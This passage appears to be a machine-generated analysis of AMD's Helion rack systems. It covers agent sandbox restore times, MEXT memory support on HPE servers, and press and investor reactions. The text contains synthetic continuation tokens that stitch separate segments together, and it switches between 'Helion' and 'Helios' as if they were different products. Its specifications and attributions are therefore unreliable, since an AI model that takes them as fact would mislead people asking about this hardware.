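An agent's pauses may be hard to predict from memory use alone, because the sandbox becomes active again whenever the model finishes its reply. The software that runs the agents can detect when a reply arrives, so it could start restoring the sandbox at that moment. A typical 0.8-gigabyte sandbox would take 0.15 to 0.4 seconds to load at the drive speeds Jaiswal and colleagues measured. That delay is small for an agent about to run a long test suite, but noticeable for one that only needs to read a file.

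HPE plans to support MEXT on some of its ProLiant servers with EPYC processors. Neither company appears to have announced support for it on Helion, and AMD does not seem to have published results for agents. Buying less memory in the hope of using MEXT later would be risky.

### How the press and investors reacted

Most of the trade press repeated AMD's specifications, but some writers raised practical doubts. Udinmwen suggested that the rack could be too much for traditional data centers. Thomas pointed out that the advertised network speed was a planned capability that AMD had not demonstrated at a customer's site. 李 was more favorable and emphasized AMD's argument that Helion would be cheaper to adopt because companies can add it to their existing equipment. Both views could be correct, since a company can order less than a full rack.

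LeMagIT presents HPE's AMD racks as an alternative to the NVIDIA-based racks that Dell sells. But Dell also supports Helion, so customers may eventually be able to buy a Helion rack from either company.

Investors' opinions of Helion itself are harder to find. Hsiao describes AMD's broader strategy as expanding from individual processors to complete racks, with Helios already bringing in revenue. Helion could increase AMD's processor sales, but other manufacturers will build and sell the racks, so AMD will probably receive much less for each rack than the customer pays.
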